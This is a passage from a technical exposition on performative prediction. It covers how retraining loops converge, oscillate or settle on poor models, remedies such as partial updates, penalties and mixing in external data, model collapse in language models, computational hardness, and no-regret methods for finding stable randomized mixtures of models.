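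The contraction ratio ρ can be above 1 even when every eigenvalue is well below 1, because ρ depends on the most that B can stretch any difference between two models in one retraining. Suppose each minute predicted for a video adds 0.75 minutes to its viewing, and each minute predicted for video A also adds 0.75 minutes to video B's viewing. Both eigenvalues are 0.75, so retraining converges, but ρ is about 1.21. If both predictions start 1 minute too high, their distance from the stable point is 1.41. The first two retrainings increase it to 1.68 and then 1.78, which would look like divergence, but it then shrinks and is 0.62 after ten retrainings.

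If the response is not linear, B contains the rates of change of G at a stable point, and the same calculation works close to that point but not necessarily further away. Estimating all of B requires many consecutive models, as Hardt's method does. But after enough rounds, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value usually dominates, so the later changes show the long-run growth or decay and the length of any cycle.

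### The 2020 credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated lender. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to data on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of their ten features: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the model's weights on them, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. These shifts did not change whether the applicant defaulted.

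The researchers added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, with γ about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. They tried values as high as 80, and only 0.01 met this condition. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. In a version with two features, a small ε led to a stable point close to the optimal one, while a large ε made the models oscillate.

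They also tried taking a single small step towards the best fit in each round. This converged for small ε as well, even though none of the values met the condition under which they had proved that the method converges. The conditions were therefore stricter than this simulation needed. It is unclear how much stricter they are than a real lender would need, because the simulated applicants all followed one formula and the lender saw the whole population without sampling error.

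### Limits on speed and the use of older data

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the general bound on the convergence rate cannot be improved without further assumptions. For any values of ε, β and γ, the paper gives an example in which retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by exactly εβ/γ each round. This is essentially the running example with a = 0 and b = ρ.

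Faster convergence would then require a different procedure. Khorsandi and colleagues fit each new model to a weighted mix of the latest data and data from earlier rounds. This doesn't change the stable points, because once the model stops changing, all the datasets in the mix come from the same distribution.

In the running example with b = −1, ordinary retraining alternates between 3 and 1. If the platform gives equal weight to the last two datasets, the models after 3 and 1 are 2, 2.5, 1.75, 1.88 and 2.19, which close in on 2 because the older data dampen the overshoot. When feedback is positive, there is no overshoot to dampen, and older data only slow convergence. With b = 0.5, the convergence factor per round is 0.5 under ordinary retraining and about 0.64 with the equal mix.

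Khorsandi and colleagues proved a modest general gain. They define sensitivity in terms of predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues do for neural networks. In that setting, the ratio √ε·M/γ must stay below 1, where M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction. Training on equal parts of the last two datasets raises this limit to about 1.155, provided that the mix of cases hardly changes between models.

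They also proved that, under the original 2020 assumptions, there are loops in which no weighting of past data shrinks the distance faster than a factor of ρ/2 per round. In their example the parameters form a chain, and each one affects only the data for itself and for the next. Information moves one link per deployment, so after ten deployments the data contain no information about the far end of a long chain, however the organization combines them.

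In their credit-scoring simulation, the gain was larger than the theorem suggests. The simulation was more likely to reject applicants with a high predicted risk, and it randomly redrew the changeable features of those it rejected. The researchers measured how much a model's loss changed after people responded to it. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change by nearly half, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories reduced it further, but by less each time, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

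### When retraining settles on a poor model

Convergence says nothing about how good the final model is. Perdomo and colleagues bounded the distance between a stable point θₛ and an optimal point θₒ:

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2L_z·ε/γ

where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the data induced by θₛ, the optimal model does worse than the stable one by at least ½γd², because the stable model is the best fit there and the loss is curved. The optimal model can only make up for this by inducing data that are easier to predict. Its data differ from those of the stable model by at most εd, which lowers the loss by at most L_z·εd. So ½γd² is at most L_z·εd, which gives the bound.

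*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) shows that if no two models induce data more than a distance B apart, a stable point's loss exceeds the optimum by at most L_z·B. The paper also notes that stable points are optimal if the lowest achievable loss is the same on every induced distribution, as it is in the running example.

A gap appears once the model affects the spread of watch times as well as their average. Kabra and Patel analyzed this case, and it takes only a small change to the running example. Keep a = 1 and b = 0.5, but let the standard deviation of watch times be 1 + 0.5θ minutes, perhaps because prominent placement attracts both fans and people who leave at once. The best fit is still the average, so retraining from 0 still settles at 2. The average loss after people respond is

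½(1 + 0.5θ)² + ½(1 − 0.5θ)² = 1 + 0.25θ²

where the first term comes from the spread and the second from the error in the predicted average. The loss is 2 at the stable point but only 1 at θ = 0, which is the optimal point. Retraining therefore starts at the best model and ends at one with twice the loss.

In general, Kabra and Patel found that the stable point's loss exceeds the optimal loss by a proportion of s²/(1 − b)², where s is now the increase in the standard deviation per predicted minute. With s = 0.1, the excess is 4% when b = 0.5 and 100% when b = 0.9. However, the platform does not always want a lower loss. The optimal model here predicts 0 minutes when people watch for 1, and achieves its low loss by hiding the video from the audience whose behavior is hard to predict.

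Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that retraining can even settle on the worst possible model. In a simple case of their example, θ lies between −10 and 10, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Here ρ is 0.75, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the models converge to 0. But the loss after deployment is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and falls to −25 at either end of the range, so every retraining makes the loss worse. The bound on the distance between the point where retraining settles and the optimal point does not help here, because it allows a distance of up to 15 and no model is more than 10 from 0.

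In this example, the stable point is the worst model when ρ is between ½ and 1, and the best when ρ is below ½. Miller and colleagues found more generally that if the model shifts the average and spread of its data linearly and the loss is convex in the data, a ratio below ½ guarantees that the loss after deployment is a bowl-shaped function of θ. An organization can then find the optimal point by deploying slightly different models and moving towards those with lower loss, which repeated retraining does not do.

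## Slowing, regularizing and mixing data so that retraining settles

When retraining oscillates or diverges, an organization can change the size of each update, the training objective, or the training data. The easiest change is to move the model only part of the way towards the new fit.

### Partial updates

In the running example, a partial update replaces θ with

θ′ = (1 − η)θ + η(a + bθ)

where the step size η is the share of the way that the model moves. Full retraining is the case η = 1. The stable point stays where it is, because a model that already equals its best fit has nowhere to go. But each round now multiplies the distance to the stable point by 1 − η(1 − b) instead of b. The updates converge when this factor is between −1 and 1, which means that η(1 − b) must lie between 0 and 2.

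With a = 10 and b = −4, the stable point is again 2. Full retraining from 2.1 gives 1.6 and then 3.6, and each error is four times as large as the last. Any positive η below 0.4 makes the same loop converge. With η = 0.3, the models after 2.1 are 1.95 and 2.025, and with η = 0.2, the first update gives exactly 2. In general, η = 1/(1 − b) reaches the stable point in one step, which is the same jump that a platform can calculate from three consecutive models.

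If b is above 1, no positive η makes retraining settle. With b = 1.2, the distance from the stable point grows by 20% per round under full retraining and still grows by 2% with η = 0.1. Smaller steps fix overshooting, but a strongly self-fulfilling loop moves the prediction away from the stable point. To reach that point, the platform would have to lower its prediction whenever people watched for longer than it predicted.

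With several parameters, each eigenvalue λ of the matrix B has its own factor, 1 − η(1 − λ). Retraining converges for small enough η exactly when every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Suppose, in the example of the video and its sequel, each predicted minute moves the other video's viewing by 1.5 minutes instead of 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 1.5i and −1.5i, and full retraining diverges. Moving only halfway (η = 0.5) shrinks the error by about 10% per round.

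Guarantees based on the contraction ratio ρ cannot show this benefit, because ρ ignores the sign of the feedback. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proved that for any ρ of 1 or more there are loops in which gradient steps fail to converge, whatever positive step sizes the organization chooses. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, studied a version of the partial update for general losses, which adds to the training loss the squared distance from the current model divided by 2s. For the loss in the running example, this is a partial update with η = s/(1 + s). Their bound on the factor per round is (1 + sεβ)/(1 + sγ). It is below 1 only if ρ is below 1, and it then rises towards 1 as s shrinks, so the theory suggests that smaller steps only slow convergence.

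Their simulation of a strategic classification problem gave different results, with a sensitivity of 5, far above what the theorem allows. Full retraining oscillated wildly, and so did the penalized version with s = 10, but with s between 1 and 5 the models settled, more slowly for smaller s. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao left the explanation open. The running example suggests that the models settled because people who game a model often create self-defeating feedback, which small steps can stabilize however strong it is.

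### Deploying after every observation or after many

Full retraining requires the whole induced distribution, but observations arrive one at a time. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model after each one. In the running example, a visitor who watches for y minutes changes the model from θ to θ + η(y − θ). Under greedy deployment, the platform deploys the new model after every update. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data induced by the same model before it deploys the result, which comes close to full retraining.

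Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain why greedy deployment can work, even though no two observations come from the same distribution, by treating the process as a fixed problem with a vanishing error. Suppose the stable point is 2, so visitors watch for 2 minutes on average when the model is 2. Under any other model θ, they watch for 2 + b(θ − 2) minutes on average. The platform is therefore estimating a fixed average of 2 from measurements with an error of b(θ − 2), which disappears as θ approaches 2. If b = 0.5 and θ = 3, visitors watch for 2.5 minutes on average, which still pulls the model toward 2. If b = 1.2, they watch for 3.2 minutes, which pulls the model further away. For general losses, the error in the slope is at most εβ times the distance to the stable point. When ρ is below 1, this error is too small to reverse the direction of the update that the fixed problem calls for.

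Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that under greedy deployment with ρ below 1, the average squared distance to the stable point shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k observations, the usual rate without feedback. The bound depends on γ − εβ instead of the curvature γ, and is proportional to 1/(γ − εβ)². In the running example, γ − εβ equals 1 − b when b is positive, so raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound about 25 times as large. For squared loss and linear feedback, Hardt's result requires only b < 1 for greedy deployment to converge with suitably shrinking steps. Negative feedback can therefore be arbitrarily strong, as with partial updates.

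The average of all the greedy models is more accurate than the latest one. Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, calculated its error for large samples. Applied to the running example with a standard deviation of s minutes between visitors, their formula gives a typical error of

s / ((1 − b)√t)

after t observations. With s = 1 and t = 10,000, this is 0.02 minutes for b = 0.5 and 0.1 minutes for b = 0.9. For b = −0.5 it is 0.007, less than the 0.01 that the platform would get without any feedback. Cutler and colleagues also proved that no other method can do better in the long run without stronger assumptions about how people respond.

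That optimality is only in the number of observations. Greedy deployment needs 10,000 deployments for 10,000 observations, and the platform has to wait for people to respond after each deployment. In lazy deployment, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues let the number of observations between deployments grow like kᵅ, where k is now the number of deployments so far. To bring the average squared distance down to δ, lazy deployment needs on the order of (1/δ)^(1/α) deployments and roughly (1/δ)^(1 + 1/α) observations, while greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ of each. If δ is 0.0001 and α is 2, then ignoring constants, lazy deployment needs 100 deployments and a million observations, while greedy deployment needs 10,000 of each.

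Drusvyatskiy and Xiao removed most of this overhead. The number of deployments in their version grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, and it needs about as many observations as greedy deployment. In the running example with b = 0.5 and s = 1, suppose we start from 0 and retrain eight times, doubling the sample each time until the last one has 10,000 observations. The early samples can be small because each later round halves the errors they cause. The eight rounds use about 20,000 observations and end with a typical error of 0.016 minutes. With the same number of observations, greedy deployment has a typical error of 0.014 minutes but deploys 20,000 models.

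In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. They used the running example with a = 10 and the credit-scoring simulator with a sensitivity of 100, about 10,000 times the limit for guaranteed convergence. In the credit-scoring simulations, lazy deployment did clearly better, and longer gaps between deployments helped. Full retraining also converged there, although it had oscillated at a sensitivity of 5 in Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's smaller simulation. Beyond the guaranteed range, an organization therefore cannot tell from the sensitivity alone whether to move towards full retraining or away from it.

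### Penalizing large predictions

A loop with b above 1 needs a different training objective. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared error. This is a standard form of regularization, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. Here its purpose is to weaken the feedback. The best fit is now the average of the data divided by 1 + δ, so retraining becomes

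θ′ = (a + bθ)/(1 + δ)

and converges from every starting point exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. The limit is a/(1 + δ − b).

Take a = 1, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5. Starting from 0, the models are 0.67, 1.2, 1.63 and so on, approaching 3.33. The stable point of the original loss is 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5, so the penalty makes retraining converge, but to a different point. When the model predicts 3.33 minutes, visitors watch for 5, so the prediction is a third too low. If the platform then dropped the penalty, the next two models would be 5 and 7, and retraining would diverge again. The penalty on distance from the current model does not move the stable point, because it is zero once the model stops changing. For the same reason, it cannot make retraining converge when b is above 1.

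The original stable point is −5 minutes of watching, which is impossible, so missing it does no harm here. But the platform has to choose δ, which determines how long people end up watching. The table again uses a = 1 and b = 1.2.

| Penalty δ | Factor per round | Final prediction (minutes) | Actual viewing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
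| 2.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.55 |

Hardt answers that the ranking of videos matters more than the level of the predictions. Suppose the model-independent signal a is 1 for one video and 2 for a better one, and b is 1.2 for both. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 3.33 and 6.67. The better video ranks first for any δ large enough to make retraining converge. At the original stable point, the predictions would be −5 and −10, which reverses the order. If a were zero for every video, the penalty would shrink all predictions to zero, so they would not give a ranking.

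The correct order depends on feedback being equally strong for all videos. If a video with a = 1 has b = 1.2 and a better one with a = 1.5 has b = 0.6, then with δ = 0.5 the predictions settle at 3.33 and 1.67. The worse video ranks higher because a prominent position helps it more. Raising δ to 5 restores the right order, with predictions of 0.21 and 0.28, but both are far below the actual watch times.

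A platform that only needs a ranking can use normalization instead, rescaling all its predictions together to a fixed size after each retraining. Hardt proved that the ranking then approaches the stable signal's ranking however strong the positive feedback is, again if the feedback is equally strong everywhere. Let φ be the angle between the predictions and the stable signal, both written as vectors, and let α be the strength of the signal. Each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(α + b). With α = 1 and b = 9, an angle of 90 degrees falls below 10 degrees within 24 retrainings. Hardt proved these results for complete populations and did not test them on data from a platform.

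### Adding data that the model did not shape

In Lee and Zrnic's formula for outside drift, data that the model did not influence weaken the feedback in proportion to their share. An organization can add such data on purpose. The platform could, for example, show videos in random order to some visitors. Suppose a = 1 and b = 1.2, and these visitors watch for 1 minute on average. If they are a quarter of the audience, the feedback falls to 0.9 and the model settles at 10 minutes. If they are half, the feedback falls to 0.6 and the model settles at 2.5 minutes. Like the penalty, the mix affects both whether the loop settles and where.

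### Language models trained on generated text

Researchers have studied mixing most closely in language models. Text that a model generates can end up on the web and then in its successors' training data. In the extreme case, each model trains only on the output of the previous one. Each model would copy its predecessor exactly if it had unlimited data and fit the data perfectly, but with a finite sample, rare phrases disappear by chance. A phrase that occurs in one text out of 1,000 has a 12% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,100 texts. If it is absent, the next model never produces it, so it cannot return. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes how such a loop ends, in the long run, with a single possible output.

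This degeneration is known as model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues with showing that indiscriminate training on generated text causes "irreversible defects", as rare events vanish and the model's behavior narrows. In their experiments, published in 2024, repeated phrases appeared within ten generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found that the drift stays bounded if developers add generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

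Hardt worked out how much real data such a loop needs under ideal conditions. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, each generation multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by λ. With 10% real text, the gap halves in seven generations. The gap still closes completely if the real share shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares over all generations is infinite. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum and leave half of the original gap forever.

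Keeping all earlier data makes this convergence much slower. If each round adds text that is 10% real to the pool, the gap shrinks roughly like t^(−0.1) after t rounds, so each halving of the gap multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about 1,000. This slowness matters if the first pool was poor. If the first pool was entirely human text, as in the remedy of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, there is no initial gap to close. The danger then comes from sampling error, which Hardt's calculation leaves out.

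It also assumes that a model generates text with exactly the probabilities it has learned. In practice, developers set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature below 1 favors likely words even more. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes temperature and training error in its analysis of a pool that grows by a fixed ratio of human to generated data. If all outcomes are equally likely in human data and training is exact, the paper's equation implies that small deviations die out only if the human share of new data exceeds 1 − T, or 20% at a temperature of 0.8. Sampling at a temperature below 1 acts like a b above 1, so the deviations die out only if the human data bring b back below 1.

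Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than an earlier bound implied. That bound used the ordinary distance between lists of probabilities, which becomes tiny when there are many outcomes, even for two distributions with no outcome in common. Their measure does not have this flaw. Their theorem gives a ratio of human to generated data that is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse. For 100 equally likely outcomes at a temperature of 1, this ratio exceeds 20,000 to 1, although their equation without training error converges for any positive ratio.

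Some of the fastest experimental collapse may be a software artifact. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own text, with no real text after the start. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the results. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct, their measure of diversity, fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. This happened because the software gave every text in a batch the same seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, and used it again in the next generation. The same random numbers therefore favored the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training made these words more likely, and the next generation's identical random numbers favored them again.

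Seven of the eight models lost diversity quickly in this way, ending between 0.045 and 0.38. When each text had its own seed, all seven stayed at 0.98 or higher. In the two models that Liu and Han tested under every rule, changing the shared seed each generation also prevented the loss, at least for three generations. Sampling errors normally differ from round to round and partly cancel out, but with a repeated seed they push the model in the same direction each time.

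Removing the repeated seed did not make the loops stable. Five models drifted slowly, as the theory of sampling error predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations, although their diversity scores stayed high because their nonsensical outputs all differed. Most of the results come from one run per setting. Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in one published study of collapse, but they did not check whether it explains the early results.

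A retraining loop may settle on a worse model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much higher loss than training on the same amount of natural data would give. By this standard, a model can collapse without getting worse from one generation to the next. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Hardt's result because the generated text there comes from the latest model and improves along with it, whereas text from a fixed, imperfect model keeps that model's errors.

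*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) tested mixtures of real and generated text, using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Models trained on 30%, 60% or 90% generated text throughout had a consistently higher loss on held-out text than a model trained only on real text, and the gap was larger at the higher shares. Training on good generated text first and on real text afterwards gave a lower loss than training on the same amount of real text alone, and more generated text increased the advantage. When the generated text was poor, later training on real text did not undo the harm.

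## What to do when no single model is stable

Slower updates, penalties and extra data all help retraining settle on one model, but some loops have no stable model. In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and no forecast matches the outcome it produces.

The earlier remedies do not create a stable point here. If each update moves only a tenth of the way to the new fit, the forecast stays near ½ but keeps crossing it, so the outcome keeps switching. Adding a penalty of θ² to the squared error halves each new fit, and the forecast settles at ½. This is the optimal point, because every forecast misses the outcome it produces by at least ½. But the outcome is then always 1, so dropping the penalty would restart the cycle.

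### Why strong feedback makes stable points hard to find

Even where a stable point exists, retraining may fail to reach it if the contraction ratio ρ is above 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable point in this case is PPAD-complete, which makes an efficient general method unlikely.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a short computer program describes a huge network in which each node has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path has to stop somewhere. But if the nodes' names are 100 bits long, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, and following the arrows could take longer than the age of the universe. "Complete"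 means that an efficient method for finding stable points could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently, including computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone.

Nobody has found an efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem, and cryptography gives a reason to doubt that one exists. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) shows that such a method would efficiently solve at least one of two problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, base the hardness on only one of them, learning with errors, which is the problem of solving noisy linear equations. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, mention recent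 preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude that claim to refute another hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. These results do not directly contradict the corresponding hypothesis for PPAD, which already allows for speedups of that size.

The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues disguises other problems as retraining loops. Take any continuous rule T that turns permitted parameters into permitted parameters. Finding a point that T leaves unchanged is hard in general. Now suppose that the data induced by θ have the average

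(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

Under squared error, retraining returns this average, so the stable points are exactly the points that T leaves unchanged. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most K, then ρ is at most 1 + λK, which is barely above 1 when λ is small. But retraining moves the model only λ times as far as T does, so when λ is small, a model that looks almost stable may still be far from solving the original problem.

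The accuracy δ that an organization wants therefore determines how far above ρ = 1 the hard cases begin. Here δ is the largest improvement that any other permitted model could make over the current one, estimated from the slope of the loss. With squared error, a linear response and parameters between 0 and 1, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than 1 + δ/0.0147. For δ = 0.001, this bound is about 1.07.

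The limits on the parameters make these linear loops hard. Without them, a stable point solves a system of linear equations, and an organization can estimate that system from d + 2 consecutive models, each with d parameters. When parameters must stay between 0 and 1, each may end up at 0, at 1 or in between. For 20 parameters, trying every combination would mean solving about 3.5 billion systems.

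Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on any unproven assumption. If an algorithm can only choose a model, deploy it and see what retraining returns, the number of retrainings it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even at a fixed accuracy. A faster computer would not reduce that number.

For an organization with ρ above 1, this rules out a general-purpose procedure that quickly finds a stable model in every loop, but the organization's own loop may still be easy. With one parameter and a continuous response, for instance, repeated halving works because a stable point lies between a value that retraining raises and one that it lowers. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that stable points are also easier to find in ordinary strategic classification, where people change their features to game a classifier, but that question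 is still open.

At ρ = 1, ordinary retraining can cycle forever, but Halpern iteration prevents this by mixing each new fit with the first model, whose weight shrinks over time. In the running example with a = 4 and b = −1, retraining from 3 alternates between 3 and 1. If the first model's weight is ½, then ⅓, ¼ and so on, the first five models are 3, 2, 2.33, 2 and 2.2, and the sequence approaches the stable point of 2. Other efficient methods work when ρ is slightly above 1. One by Jelena Diakonikolas works when ρ exceeds 1 by up to an amount proportional to δ, and the hard cases begin at an excess of the same order.

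### Randomizing over several models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles, the missing stable point and the hard search, by letting the organization choose a model at random. Let μ be the probabilities with which it draws each model. A person responds to the model actually drawn, so the data come from D(θ) with θ drawn from μ. The mixture μ is stable to accuracy δ if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + δ, with θ ~ μ and z ~ D(θ)

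The left side is the average loss when each model is scored on the data it induces. The right side is the average loss of one fixed alternative, θ′, on the same pooled data. The difference between the two averages is the mixture's stability gap. If μ always draws the same model and δ is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary definition of a stable point.

In the threshold example, suppose the organization draws 0.5 or 0.51 with equal probability. The forecast 0.5 leads to the outcome 1 and a squared error of 0.25, while 0.51 leads to the outcome 0 and a squared error of 0.2601, so the average is about 0.255. Half of the pooled outcomes are 1, so the best single forecast for them is 0.5. Its average squared error is 0.25, about 0.005 lower than that of the random draw.

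Moving the two forecasts closer together makes the gap as small as the organization likes, but never zero. A gap of zero would require an average error of at most 0.25. Only forecasting ½ every time achieves that, but then every outcome is 1 and the best fit is 1, so the gap is still not zero. Exact stability can therefore be impossible even for mixtures, so the guarantees are all approximate. An equal mixture of 0 and 1, the two models from ordinary retraining, has a much larger gap of 0.75 because each forecast is off by 1.

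### How no-regret learning produces a stable mixture

Farina and Perdomo use online learning to find a stable mixture in any loop. Online learning studies how to make decisions one at a time without assumptions about what comes next. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round goes to zero. This must hold for every sequence of losses, even if an opponent picks each loss after seeing the learner's model.

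Their theorem states that if a no-regret algorithm deploys θ₁, …, θ_T and learns from one observation of each model's induced data, then the mixture that draws each of these models with probability 1/T has an expected gap of at most Regret/T. The proof starts from the disadvantage of this mixture compared with an arbitrary fixed model θ*:

(1/T) Σₜ E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z ~ D(θₜ)

The organization cannot observe these expected differences. In round t it sees only one data point, zₜ, for which the difference is ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*). Let Vₜ be the expected difference minus the observed one. The disadvantage is then the average of the Vₜ plus the average of the observed differences.

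The algorithm chose θₜ before zₜ arrived, and zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so Vₜ is zero on average given everything that happened earlier. The running total of the Vₜ terms is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler's expected winnings are zero however they use past results to set the next stake. Similarly, the expected total of the Vₜ terms is zero even though each model depends on the earlier data.

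By definition, the observed differences add up to at most the regret, so their average is at most Regret/T. Because θ* was arbitrary, no fixed model beats the mixture by more than this. The argument never compares the data induced by two different models, so it requires no limit on sensitivity and holds even when D is discontinuous.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on the loss. In the table, M is the steepest slope of the loss, W is the greatest distance between two permitted models, and log is the natural logarithm.

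| Loss | Learning rule | Bound on the expected gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient steps of size W/(M√t) | 3MW/(2√T) |
| Strongly convex | Gradient steps of size 1/(γt), or refitting to all past data | M²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared error or log loss in d parameters | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | proportional to d·log(T)/T |

The last row matters because, for a linear model with several features, the squared error on a single data point is not strongly convex in the parameters. The parameters can move in some directions without changing the prediction for that point, so the error stays constant there.

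These bounds hold on average over many possible histories, but an organization experiences only one, in which the Vₜ terms cancel only roughly. Farina and Perdomo bound the remainder with a term that shrinks like 1/√T, and leave open whether a single history can match the faster rates in the table.

The convexity assumption is harder to drop. Farina and Perdomo describe a loop in which the outcome z always equals the forecast θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the forecast gets further from the outcome. Every forecast is exactly right, so it gets the worst possible loss, 1. For any mixture of forecasts, either always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would have lowered the average loss on the pooled data by at least 0.25, so no mixture is close to stable. The guarantees in the table do not cover neural networks, because their losses are usually not convex in their parameters.

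### The threshold example with all past data

Ordinary retraining fits each model to the latest data only, and its cycle between 0 and 1 shows that it is not a no-regret algorithm. Refitting to all the data so far is one if the loss is strongly convex. In the threshold example, the new forecast is then the average of all past outcomes. Start from 0. The outcome is 1, so the next forecast is 1, which makes the outcome 0. The average is now ½, which leads to the outcome 1, and so on:

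0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

Every second forecast is exactly ½, and the rest approach ½ from above. Older data dampen the swings because each new outcome moves the average less than the one before. This is in effect a partial update whose step size shrinks like 1/t.

The uniform mixture over the first 10 forecasts has a gap of 0.19. The gap falls to 0.025 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000. With M and γ both equal to 2, the bound for strongly convex losses is 0.056 after 100 rounds. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 760 rounds under that bound and 90,000 under the bound for general convex losses.

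### Finding a mixture with few deployments

Each of those rounds deploys a new model, which is unrealistic for an organization that can deploy only a few dozen a year. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo published a method that reaches accuracy δ in about d log(1/δ) deployments, up to further logarithmic factors.

The method uses S(θ), the average slope of the loss at θ on the data that θ induces. The organization can estimate S(θ) by deploying θ once. If the loss is convex, switching from θ to θ′ would lower the loss on these data by at most S(θ)·(θ − θ′). It is therefore enough to find a mixture for which this bound, averaged over the models drawn, is at most δ for every θ′.

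The algorithm deploys a model from the middle of the permitted region and measures the slope of the loss on the data that model produces. It then discards the part of the region where the slope predicts a higher loss, and picks the next model from the middle of what remains. If some θ′ were clearly better than every deployed model on that model's own data, θ′ and the models close to it would never be discarded. Once the remaining region is too small to contain them all, no such θ′ can exist.

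Suppose every θ′ fails against some deployed model. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that there is a single set of probabilities for drawing the deployed models such that every θ′ fails against the resulting mixture. The organization can compute these probabilities from its records without deploying any more models.

In the threshold example, the first deployed forecast is 0.5, the middle of the range. The outcome is 1, so a higher forecast would have been better, and the range narrows to 0.5 to 1. Deploying 0.75 gives the outcome 0, which narrows the range to 0.5 to 0.75. The next forecasts are 0.625, 0.5625 and so on. After eight deployments the latest forecast is about 0.504, and an equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.504 has a gap of 0.002. The uniform mixture from refitting to all past data needs more than 1,600 rounds to reach that gap, partly because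 its poor early models stay in the mixture. Its last two models alone would reach it after 130 rounds.

Farina and Perdomo also proved that almost no improvement is possible at high accuracy. If δ is below a constant divided by d, any method needs on the order of d log(1/δ) deployments in the worst case. They constructed loops in which deploying θ reveals only the height and slope of a hidden bowl-shaped function at θ. The average of a stable mixture is then close to the lowest point of the bowl, so finding the mixture takes at least as many deployments as finding that point, for which lower bounds were already known.

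This approach requires many deployments when the model has many parameters. With d = 100 and δ = 0.001, d log(1/δ) is about 690, ignoring constants, which would take 19 years at three deployments a month. Each deployment also needs on the order of 1/δ² observations, or 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex. For large models and modest accuracy, plain gradient steps may need fewer deployments, because their bound does not depend directly on d. If M and W are both 1, the bound for reaching a gap of 0.1 is 225 rounds, whether the model has ten parameters or a million.

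### Replacing the mixture with its average model

If ρ is at most 1, an organization that does not want to randomize forever can instead deploy the average of the models in the mixture, but only if the mixture meets a stricter condition than stability.

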